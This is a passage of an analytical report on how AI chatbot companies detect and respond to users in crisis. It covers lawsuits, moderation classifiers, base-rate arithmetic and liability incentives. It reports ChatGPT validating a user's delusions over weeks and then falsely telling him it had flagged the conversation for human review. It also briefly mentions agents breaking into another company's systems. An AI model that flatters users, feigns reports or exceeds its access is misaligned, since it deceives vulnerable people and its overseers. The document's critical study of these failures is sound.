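In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that "require more context". The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. Its public statement doesn't mention the moderation scores, although they had been public since August, when Hendrix (2025) quoted them from the original complaint in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

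OpenAI's defense and the alleged scores are compatible. If ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times, it repeatedly responded to signs of risk, but suggesting help in a chat doesn't alert anyone outside it.

The Times's finding and the complaint can also both be true. A moderation system can score every message and store the results while investigators see only the cases that match their own searches. If no rule sends self-harm flags to a reviewer, hundreds can accumulate unread. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, OpenAI needed a new rule more than a new classifier. Based on the complaint's figures, a rule that sent any account with ten self-harm flags in a week to a reviewer would have selected this one by April at the latest.

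### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, tried to alert OpenAI himself. According to Michigan Public (2026), he had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

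Brooks later sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes extensively from his chats, though his lawyers chose the excerpts. ChatGPT named his theory "chronoarithmics" and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications. It helped him write warnings to organizations including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. When they didn't reply, it told him that at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

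According to the complaint, Brooks had no history of mental illness. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, forgot to eat and withdrew from his family. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On May 13 he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-play, and it replied that it wasn't and that he wasn't imagining things. On May 19 he told it that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT listed reasons why he wasn't delusional, including that he kept questioning himself.

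Brooks finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This one answer doesn't show that Gemini was the safer product, because it had the advantage of starting without three weeks of conversation in which it had already agreed with him.

He then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually said it had reinforced a false narrative. When he asked it to report what had happened, it replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI. When he demanded proof, it said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

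ChatGPT told the user that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, but Adler explained that it had no ability to do so. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot's claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check. OpenAI confirmed that they were untrue. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* (Wilkins) adds that ChatGPT has no access to the system that flags conversations, so it could not have checked whether a flag existed. False assurances like these are also a failure of detection, because a user who believes he has already reported a problem has less reason to report it again.

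Brooks reported it again by email. According to the complaint, it took several messages to get past the automated replies. A support agent then wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and that it pointed to a critical failure in OpenAI's safeguards. Adler, who read the correspondence, told Nolan that the replies were largely generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalization settings. Although the agent had recognized that the case was serious, support staff did not pass it to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team, and they may have had no working way to do so.

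An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. But Brooks's delusion began after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, the update that everyone had noticed, and announced what it had learned, so the withdrawal did not protect him.

### Classifiers that could have flagged ChatGPT's replies

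With Brooks's permission, as Futurism reported, Adler went through more than a million words of his chats. He also scored some of ChatGPT's replies with classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop and publish. In one conversation with more than 200 replies, the classifiers flagged the following shares, according to a chart that the Brooks complaint reproduces:

| What the classifier looks for | Share of ChatGPT's replies flagged |
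|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His results support the claim that the behavior was detectable, but they don't show how well the classifiers would have distinguished Brooks from other users. Adler analyzed a conversation he already knew had gone badly, and he noted that the rate varied between conversations. If the same classifiers flagged 70% of ChatGPT's replies to ordinary users at the time, a rate of 86% for Brooks would not stand out much.

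OpenAI could have answered this question by running the classifiers on a random sample of chats. Even a high rate everywhere would have been useful information. If the classifiers flagged 30% of replies before an update and 50% after it, the company would know that the update had made the chatbot more agreeable, without identifying or diagnosing any users.

The classifiers came from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI and MIT study that also included the monthlong experiment. The researchers used these automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in about three million ChatGPT conversations. Most users in the analysis treated the chatbot neutrally or as a tool for tasks, but a small group of very heavy users had conversations that often contained emotional cues.

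People who were lonely at the start of the experiment tended to have worse well-being at the end, and so did the heaviest users. Voice models were associated with better well-being after the researchers accounted for how long people used them. Before Brooks asked his question about pi, the researchers had already published their finding that heavy use was worth watching. Brooks, at more than 14 hours a day, was an extreme example of it.

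Turning a research classifier into a monitoring system requires measuring its errors on live traffic, paying to run it and deciding what a flag should trigger. These are good reasons not to act on every flag immediately, but weaker reasons not to examine a sample.

Some monitors are designed to use the context that message-by-message scoring ignores. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an experimental monitor for one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot. After each new message from the user or the chatbot, a language model rereads the whole conversation and checks whether such a bond is forming. It repeats the check several times for each message, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. Rereading everything also gets more expensive as a conversation grows, and monitoring matters most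 in the longest conversations.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates cover three kinds of warning sign. The table adds what the percentages mean for 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
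| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding the rows together would double-count people who show more than one kind of sign.

These estimates include all users who show signs of trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many of the 560,000 would presumably have been ill anyway, and some may have received good replies. The estimates also cover a single week, so more people would show such signs at some point in a year. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI based its figures for psychosis and attachment on a sample of conversations that took place after the release of GPT-5. Those figures therefore don't measure how common the problem was in the spring, when ChatGPT was more likely to validate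 delusions.

OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. Outsiders can't check them without access to the conversations. Adler has urged companies to disclose more, but in a passage that Santa Clara University quotes, he cautions that they tend to publish analyses that make them look good.

### Why most flags on single messages are wrong

Rare signs are hard to find even with a good classifier. Suppose that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. The classifier's two rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a task on which clinicians often disagree.

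In a million messages, 100 show real signs, and the classifier catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Of the 1,090 flagged messages, only 90 are real, or about 8%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, b is the base rate and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. When b is very small, the result depends mostly on how b compares with f. Here ordinary messages outnumber the real cases by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

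Catching every real case (s = 100%) would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false flags to 0.01% of ordinary messages would raise it to 47%, but to do that, a company would usually have to raise the threshold and miss more real cases.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing its search to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. How many it can accept depends on what it does when a conversation is flagged. If only 8% of flags are correct, that may be good enough for switching a conversation to a safer model, since the 92% who didn't need the switch lose little, but it would be indefensible as grounds for calling the police.

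The same arithmetic makes the prevalence estimates uncertain. In the example, the classifier flags 0.109% of messages, about 11 times the true rate, so the company has to correct for its errors:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The formula gives the right answer of 0.01% when f is set at 0.1%, but a small error in f changes the result substantially. If f is really 0.09%, the true rate is 0.021%, more than twice as high. If f is really 0.11%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. A false-alarm rate this low can be hard to measure to within a tenth of its value, so a company needs people to check many flagged and unflagged messages before it can trust its estimate. OpenAI does not publish the error rates behind its figures.

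### Scoring a person over many messages

A company can do much better by looking for repeated signs, because a person in a manic episode usually shows more than one. OpenAI's estimates suggest that about one in seven messages from affected users shows signs (0.01% of messages divided by 0.07% of users), assuming these users send as many messages as everyone else.

Suppose a million users each send 100 messages in a week. About 700 of them are affected, and each of those 700 sends about 14 messages that show signs. The classifier is the same as before.

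| Rule for flagging a user | Affected users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged message | 700 | 95,000 | 0.7% |
| At least three flagged messages | 700 | 150 | 82% |

Flagging everyone with a single suspicious message produces many more false alarms than one might expect, because an ordinary user with 100 messages has 100 chances of being flagged by mistake. Requiring three flags removes nearly all of these mistakes while still catching the affected users.

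In practice the improvement would be smaller, because false alarms aren't independent. A novelist writing a manic character, or a nursing student revising for an exam, may set off the classifier repeatedly. If one user in a thousand does this, the three-flag rule wrongly selects another 1,000 people, and the share of correct flags falls from 82% to 38%. That is still far better than 8%, but a longer record of similarly misleading conversations would not raise it.

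A classifier can also miss many messages for the same reason. The man in the composite case writes mostly about his company, his sister and his resignation letter. If a classifier trained on more obvious symptoms catches only 10% of messages like his, the three-flag rule will find only about 16% of people like him. Changes over time might reveal more, such as messages at four in the morning from someone who used to stop at eleven, or a jump from ten messages a day to 300. Late nights and heavy use are weak evidence on their own, since students and programmers have them too, but they can strengthen other evidence.

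The Raine complaint alleges a high volume of messages and a rising number of flags. At its peak, the exchange reportedly exceeded 650 messages a day, or about 4,550 a week. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about five flags in such a week, but the complaint alleges more than 20. The comparison is rough because the real error rate may have been higher, given the low threshold. Still, it shows why a weekly total can justify a closer look when most of the individual scores would not.

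### Who reads the flagged conversations

Even an accurate search can flag more accounts than reviewers can handle. With 800 million weekly users, the three-flag rule would select about 680,000 accounts a week, about 120,000 of them by mistake. At ten minutes per account, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers for psychosis and mania alone. The tiny review team that Pulitzer Center described could read only a small fraction of these conversations. A company has to automate most of its responses and save reviewers for cases where a mistake would be serious.

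The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a company can review a flagged account and still not alert anyone outside. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for discussions of violence, and the company banned it. Staff considered alerting the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible threat. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed the ban and its decision only after the attack. The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because far more people write about violence than commit it. A better classifier would not have helped in this case, since OpenAI's systems had already flagged the account and the company had to decide how to respond.

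### Learning from conversations without reading them

A company can study its chatbot's failures without having staff read the chats. The largest public example is the Anthropic study that found above-average ratings from users with false beliefs. Besides the rated conversations, its researchers analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Language models labeled and summarized these conversations, and the researchers worked with totals and grouped summaries instead of individual transcripts.

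Anthropic found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, or 0.08%. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations that could mislead the user, whether or not the user was ill. Anthropic's measure is more useful for judging the chatbot because the company can lower it by changing the model.

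Like OpenAI's search of past conversations, this method can improve the next model but can't help the person who is about to resign from their job, because staff see only totals. An automatic response within the chat avoids some of this difficulty, because a program can detect the signs and switch to a safer model or suggest a break without showing the conversation to anyone.

### The privacy objection

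Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, some of them because no person is listening. If they expect a stranger to read their messages, they may stop talking about suicide, and the company will lose the chance to respond well. Classifier scores are sensitive too, because a record that someone showed signs of psychosis on a particular night could harm them if it leaked or if a court ordered the company to produce it. When the signs are rare, most of the people flagged may not have the condition.

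Human review has attracted the most opposition, including a class action in September 2026. Cox reported on the reading of chats to train a product, which is different from reading them to protect someone in danger, but a user who confided in the chatbot may object to both.

Against Behavioral Surveillance (2026), an anonymous campaign page, also objects to automatic scoring. It argues that the classifiers in the OpenAI and MIT study treat the user as the source of risk and ignore the company's design choices, and that the study discloses no false-positive rates. The point about false positives is important because the base-rate calculation shows how much depends on error rates. The argument about design is less persuasive, since Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT, which tests whether design affects well-being. The classifiers that Adler used on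 Brooks's chats also score the chatbot's behavior, not the user's mental state.

Scoring the chatbot's replies is probably the best compromise for finding faults in a model. It requires no diagnosis, works on a random sample, and can detect excessive agreement with people who show no obvious symptoms. But a program still has to process private conversations, and scoring can't replace a search for users in immediate danger. For that search, a company has to decide in advance which signs justify an automatic change in the chat, which justify showing the conversation to a reviewer, and which justify telling somebody else. It also has to tell users what it has decided, because they can't judge what is safe to confide without knowing who might read it.

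## Incentives against looking, and incentives to look

A company that could search conversations for failures, or test its model on simulated patients, may still decide not to. Looking costs money, and a bad result can cause bigger problems, because the company must then change a product that people like or explain later why it didn't. Not looking can also hurt the company if a family, a reporter or a state attorney general finds the failure first.

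### A simple decision model

Suppose a company is deciding whether to search for a failure it doesn't yet know about. The search is worthwhile for the company if

pG > S + p(F + K)

where p is the chance that the search finds a failure, G is what the company gains by finding and fixing it, and S is the cost of the search. F is the cost of the fix in lost use, and K is the added liability from having known. The company pays for the search whatever happens, but the other terms matter only if it finds something.

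A company's gain from looking for failures has two parts. One is what it would pay to spare its users the harm, even if nobody ever found out. The other is what it would lose in damages, penalties and trust if a failure were exposed, multiplied by the chance that outsiders would otherwise expose it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of finding a failure. Fixing the failure would cost $30 million in lost use, and knowing about it would add $10 million in liability. The company would pay $5 million to spare its users the harm, and exposure would cost it $200 million. If outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing the failure, G, the gain from finding it, is $25 million. The expected gain from searching is then $12.5 million, less than the expected cost of $22 million. If outsiders have a 50% chance, the expected gain rises to $52.5 million. The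 expected gain matches the expected cost when the outsiders' chance is about 20%.

A company that isn't trying to avoid the answer may still not search because it thinks a problem is unlikely. If it believes there is only a 1% chance that anything is wrong, it expects to gain about $1 million from searching, even when outsiders have a 50% chance of exposing a failure, and that is less than the $2 million the search alone costs. Evidence that the risk is real could persuade the company to search even if the law stayed the same.

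Learning that its chatbot fails vulnerable users can leave a company worse off, because a court may punish it for ignoring what it learned. In most decisions, people can ignore extra information without harm. The added liability is small if the company fixes the failure promptly and largest if it does nothing, so a company that expects the fix to be expensive has the strongest reason not to look.

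Cost is probably the weakest deterrent to looking. Running Moore and colleagues' delusion test on GPT-4o cost about $100, excluding staff time. Reading every flagged account after launch would cost far more, but a company can learn a lot from a random sample.

### Growth and the cost of a fix

OpenAI began to measure use of ChatGPT closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time, because until then the priority had been research demonstrations that impressed people. Return rates later helped persuade OpenAI to release the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts.

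Users then gave OpenAI evidence that a safer model could be less popular. After GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, some called it colder and compared the change to losing a friend. Altman responded in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company let customers choose a friendlier personality and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

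The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who had access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". This is a reasonable account for most users, but growth in daily users can also come from dependence. By October OpenAI had a separate measure of dependence, its estimate of heightened attachment. The Times described only one of the memo's goals, so the others may have dealt with safety.

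The Code Orange message is good evidence that managers were worried about losing usage, but not that they told anyone to weaken a safeguard or stop a search for failures. That October, OpenAI also released an update that scored far better than the August model on the company's test of conversations about psychosis and mania.

OpenAI also didn't need to keep vulnerable users to come close to its growth target. Its estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, and heightened attachment add up to at most 0.37% of weekly users, or about 3 million people. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every day, so a 5% increase meant at least 10 million more.

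How much a fix reduces chatbot use therefore depends mostly on how other users react to it. GPT-5 changed the chatbot's manner for all users, and some of them complained. By contrast, OpenAI's safety summaries made no meaningful difference to user preference. If that result holds more widely, a safeguard that acts only in risky conversations barely reduces use.

Safer replies can also be more useful. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025, said GPT-5 gave advice suited to the user's symptoms, while a generic reply would only recommend a crisis hotline. She found that it still missed harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

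Replies that encouraged emotional reliance later became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which fits the idea that pressure to be warmer had a downside. But no public document connects that rise to the growth target, so the inference that growth pressure caused it is fairly weak.

### How knowledge can add to liability

Under US law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. By Hand's formula, it would be negligent to skip a $1 million test that would have cut the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point, because the test's expected benefit was $5 million.

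Hand's comparison resembles the company's decision model, except that it counts the whole harm to users instead of only the part the company expects to pay for. One purpose of liability is to bring what the company expects to pay closer to the whole harm.

A claim of failure to warn says that a company knew or should have known about a danger its customers wouldn't recognize, and didn't tell them. "Should have known" covers what a reasonable company would have found out. The details vary by state, but the main claims differ in how much a company gains from not having looked:

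| Claim or penalty | Role of the company's knowledge | Value of not having looked |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen the harm | Limited, if a reasonable company would have looked |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of the danger | Limited, for the same reason |
| Deceptive practice (Florida) | None required if a claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Little |
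| Civil penalty (Florida) | The company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive | Limited |
| Punitive damages (many states) | The company consciously disregarded a danger | Considerable |

The Florida rows follow the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which quotes the state's consumer protection law. The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. That is an extreme case, not a forecast, but it shows how much a company's liability can depend on what it should have known.

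Internal research becomes evidence through discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents, including test results, emails and chat messages. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but it can't hide ordinary research by sending a lawyer a copy.

Government investigators can demand documents even before a lawsuit. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged, and investigators also wanted details of ChatGPT's sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* adds that the states asked for internal policies governing the models, and that OpenAI says it is cooperating.

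Plaintiffs can also use what a company publishes about its own faults against it. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might respond to unsafe input with undesirable content, such as advice on committing crimes. The Florida Attorney General cites this as proof that OpenAI had known for years that its product advised people on dangerous acts. In the same complaint, the Attorney General quotes OpenAI's statement that the withdrawn GPT-4o update had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". A company's lawyers could conclude that it should publish less.

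*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by the legal commentator The Innovation Attorney, uses OpenAI's account of the update to explain how the company may have broken consumer protection law. On this reading, releasing a model without adequate testing, while knowing that its training put approval ahead of accuracy, may be an unfair practice. OpenAI has not admitted knowing this. If employees did discuss sycophancy on Slack before the release, as three of them told the Times, those messages could matter more in court than anything OpenAI has published.

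The Tumbler Ridge case may be the clearest example of how reviewing an account can expose a company to liability. OpenAI had flagged and banned the future attacker's account but decided not to alert the police. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026 over the shooting. If OpenAI had never reviewed the account, there would have been no decision to criticize, although the province could still have asked why nobody was looking.

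American law already gives companies some protection when they fix a product after it causes harm. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using such a repair to prove that the company was negligent, and most states have similar rules. Without this protection, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. The rule generally doesn't cover research done before the harm, so searching for unknown failures is legally riskier than repairing known ones.

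Ignorance is only a partial defense. It may spare a company punitive damages and leave plaintiffs with less evidence, but it doesn't defeat a claim that the company should have known. A company also stops being ignorant once somebody warns it. OpenAI received warnings from users who emailed its leaders, from Allan Brooks and, years earlier, from Krueger's tests. After warnings like these, a company will find it hard to argue that a reasonable company wouldn't have looked further.

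No public document shows that OpenAI avoided a search to limit its liability, so that motive is an inference. There is some evidence against it. OpenAI let its researchers publish the unflattering results of their study with MIT and later published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, both of which gave future plaintiffs useful material. Investigators may also not have been looking for distress in early 2025 because they expected to find little, were short of staff, or had formed their habits while searching for fraud and foreign influence operations.

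### Meta's halted and restricted research

The best documented parallel comes from social media. In a November 2025 filing in federal court in California, US school districts suing Meta, which owns Facebook, described a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to the filing, which quotes internal documents, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by negative media coverage, even though some of its staff considered it valid.

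Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had worked for years to make its products safer for teenagers. The objection to the method has some merit, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But every study of this kind has that weakness, and a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study. The documents support the claim that Meta stopped looking after an unwelcome result, but its reason for stopping is disputed.

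A ruling in another case bears more directly on motive. In October 2025, a District of Columbia Superior Court judge found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. The judge ruled that Meta could not keep those communications confidential. Meta called them routine and appropriate legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings. The judge was deciding which documents the District could use, not whether Meta had broken the law.

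If the judge's reading is right, a large company changed what it let its researchers write down because knowing more would increase its liability. This doesn't show that AI companies did the same, and OpenAI published its study of heavy use.

Restricting research did not protect Meta. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. The state had argued that Meta knew they weren't. A judge ordered another $567 million in relief in August 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, and Meta agreed to a settlement with the states that could cost it up to $18 billion.

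The New Mexico claim relied on both what the company knew privately and how it reassured the public. A company can reduce that kind of liability by looking less, but also by promising less or telling users what it has found.

### Why catastrophic risks came first

Companies also have limited attention, and OpenAI's strictest pre-launch tests focused on other dangers. Its preparedness team evaluates new models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In spring 2025, most of the tests that could block an OpenAI launch concerned malicious users.

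There is a good case for this priority. If a release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. A company can withdraw an update that makes its chatbot flatter users within days, but restoring an earlier model would not undo an attack. The dangers are also not purely hypothetical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the new state lawsuits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems.

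The argument that a company can fix ordinary failures after launch assumes that somebody is watching for them. At a conference in April 2025, Altman said that OpenAI learns to make its systems safe by releasing them step by step while little is at stake. But without looking for signs of distress, OpenAI had no reliable way to learn about this kind of harm. If testing before launch is spent on catastrophic risks, monitoring after launch becomes more important.

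Putting catastrophic risks first also doesn't explain why there was no sycophancy evaluation, which needs different experts from a bioweapons evaluation and a small fraction of the staff. That priority is a reason to spend more on those risks, but not to spend almost nothing on a failure that users were already reporting.

Even catastrophic risks may have received less attention than OpenAI promised. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI moved up the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and went ahead even though safety staff asked for more time. The complaint quotes the preparedness team admitting that the process was "squeezed". It also alleges that a team working on how to control future AI received 1–2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%. Most of these claims come from press interviews with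 insiders and former employees, and the complaint presents only the state's side.

If the allegations are true, launch dates and commercial products took priority over tests for catastrophic risks as well as tests for vulnerable users, so the two kinds of tests were not simply competing with each other. Even so, more time for catastrophic-risk tests in 2024 would not by itself have revealed how GPT-4o treats someone with a delusion, and it could not have covered the April 2025 update, which did not yet exist.

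### What the lawsuits of 2026 allege

Dozens of people and families have sued OpenAI. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing some of them, announced three more cases. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern users who say ChatGPT's manipulation led to psychosis. Claims across the three suits include negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

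The group expects these cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that already covers many earlier ones. Coordination can make internal records more important, because plaintiffs in many cases may be able to use the same documents.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company failed to warn users, sold ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and falsely claimed the testing was adequate. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If a court agreed, that could change incentives more than a corporate fine would, because the person approving a release would share the cost of a bad decision.

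Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its harmful products were safe. The states also cite ChatGPT's agreeableness and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to build dependency. These features alone don't prove that motive, because a company might also make a chatbot warm so that it is pleasant to use.

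The eight suits share lawyers and large identical passages, so they are better understood as one set of allegations in eight courts than as eight independent investigations. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman that month. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that they broke consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

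In reply to the eight states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that no system can be perfect and that policy should apply to the whole industry. Newsroom America expects the company to argue in court that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong safeguards over the past year. The second argument is about causation, which is difficult to settle from chat logs alone.

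No trial has tested the states' allegations. OpenAI has admitted some of the underlying facts, including that it released a sycophantic update and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It has not admitted that it deceived consumers or that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

A company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit before any verdict. In the decision model, both the chance of exposure and its cost have risen since early 2025. The cost may still look modest to OpenAI, which is worth more than $850 billion according to Florida's complaint. The $942 million total in New Mexico is about 0.1% of that, and even $18 billion is only about 2%.

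Court orders could matter more than money. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, two days before the eight states sued OpenAI. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued the company, saying their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

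It would be easy to conclude that lawsuits over harm to vulnerable users had destroyed a chatbot company. The company's finances suggest otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes figures that its chief executive gave the court, as first reported by the news site 404 Media:

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
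| Computing, January–August 2026 | About $7 million |
| Pay and benefits, January–August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |

Even in 2026, after deep cuts, computing alone cost Character.ai more than it had ever earned in a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company partly blamed legal costs, but that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The lawsuits probably hastened the failure and made it harder to avoid.

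The bankruptcy also shows that liability has limits as an incentive. The winning bids, announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), total a little over $52 million. A company worth that much has no more to lose from a $375 million verdict than from a $52 million one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is most serious for small companion apps, which did badly in the 2026 tests of suicidal conversations. The filings Bot Mutiny reviewed don't address how the lawsuits against Character.AI will be treated.

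Forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case asking for consumer protections in any sale. The company had restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, but the states object that these limits are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

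Smirks and Pangs, which won the auction for the platform, has committed to maintaining its safety standards. It will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories but no accounts or data of users under 18. As of early December, the sale still needed court approval. A buyer that takes over the chats could search them for past failures, but it has little reason to unless somebody requires it or it expects to be held responsible.

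### Whether testing or disclosure changed

OpenAI made some of its changes before the lawsuits. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave employees a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Many told him afterwards how important the work was, and some described difficult experiences their relatives and friends had had. OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, on August 7, and Adam Raine's parents sued later that month. Concern inside the company and embarrassment over the April update must therefore explain part of the change.

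Between the Raine lawsuit and November 2025, OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis, added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests, started searching for discussions of suicide, and introduced alerts for parents. The timing is consistent with the lawsuit speeding up this work, but OpenAI had already begun some of it, and no public document shows what it would have done otherwise.

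The evidence from 2026 is weaker. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida sued, but it may well have begun planning the product before the lawsuit. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, all features that a judge or parent can see. A new test or a published count of failures would do more to reveal the next problem, but future plaintiffs could also quote it.

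## Who found the failures, and how long it took

In most of the best-known cases, an outsider made the failure public. It was a former patient, a bereaved mother, a reporter or a state attorney general. But several of the companies had received some kind of warning months or years earlier, so the person who made a failure public was often not the first to notice it.

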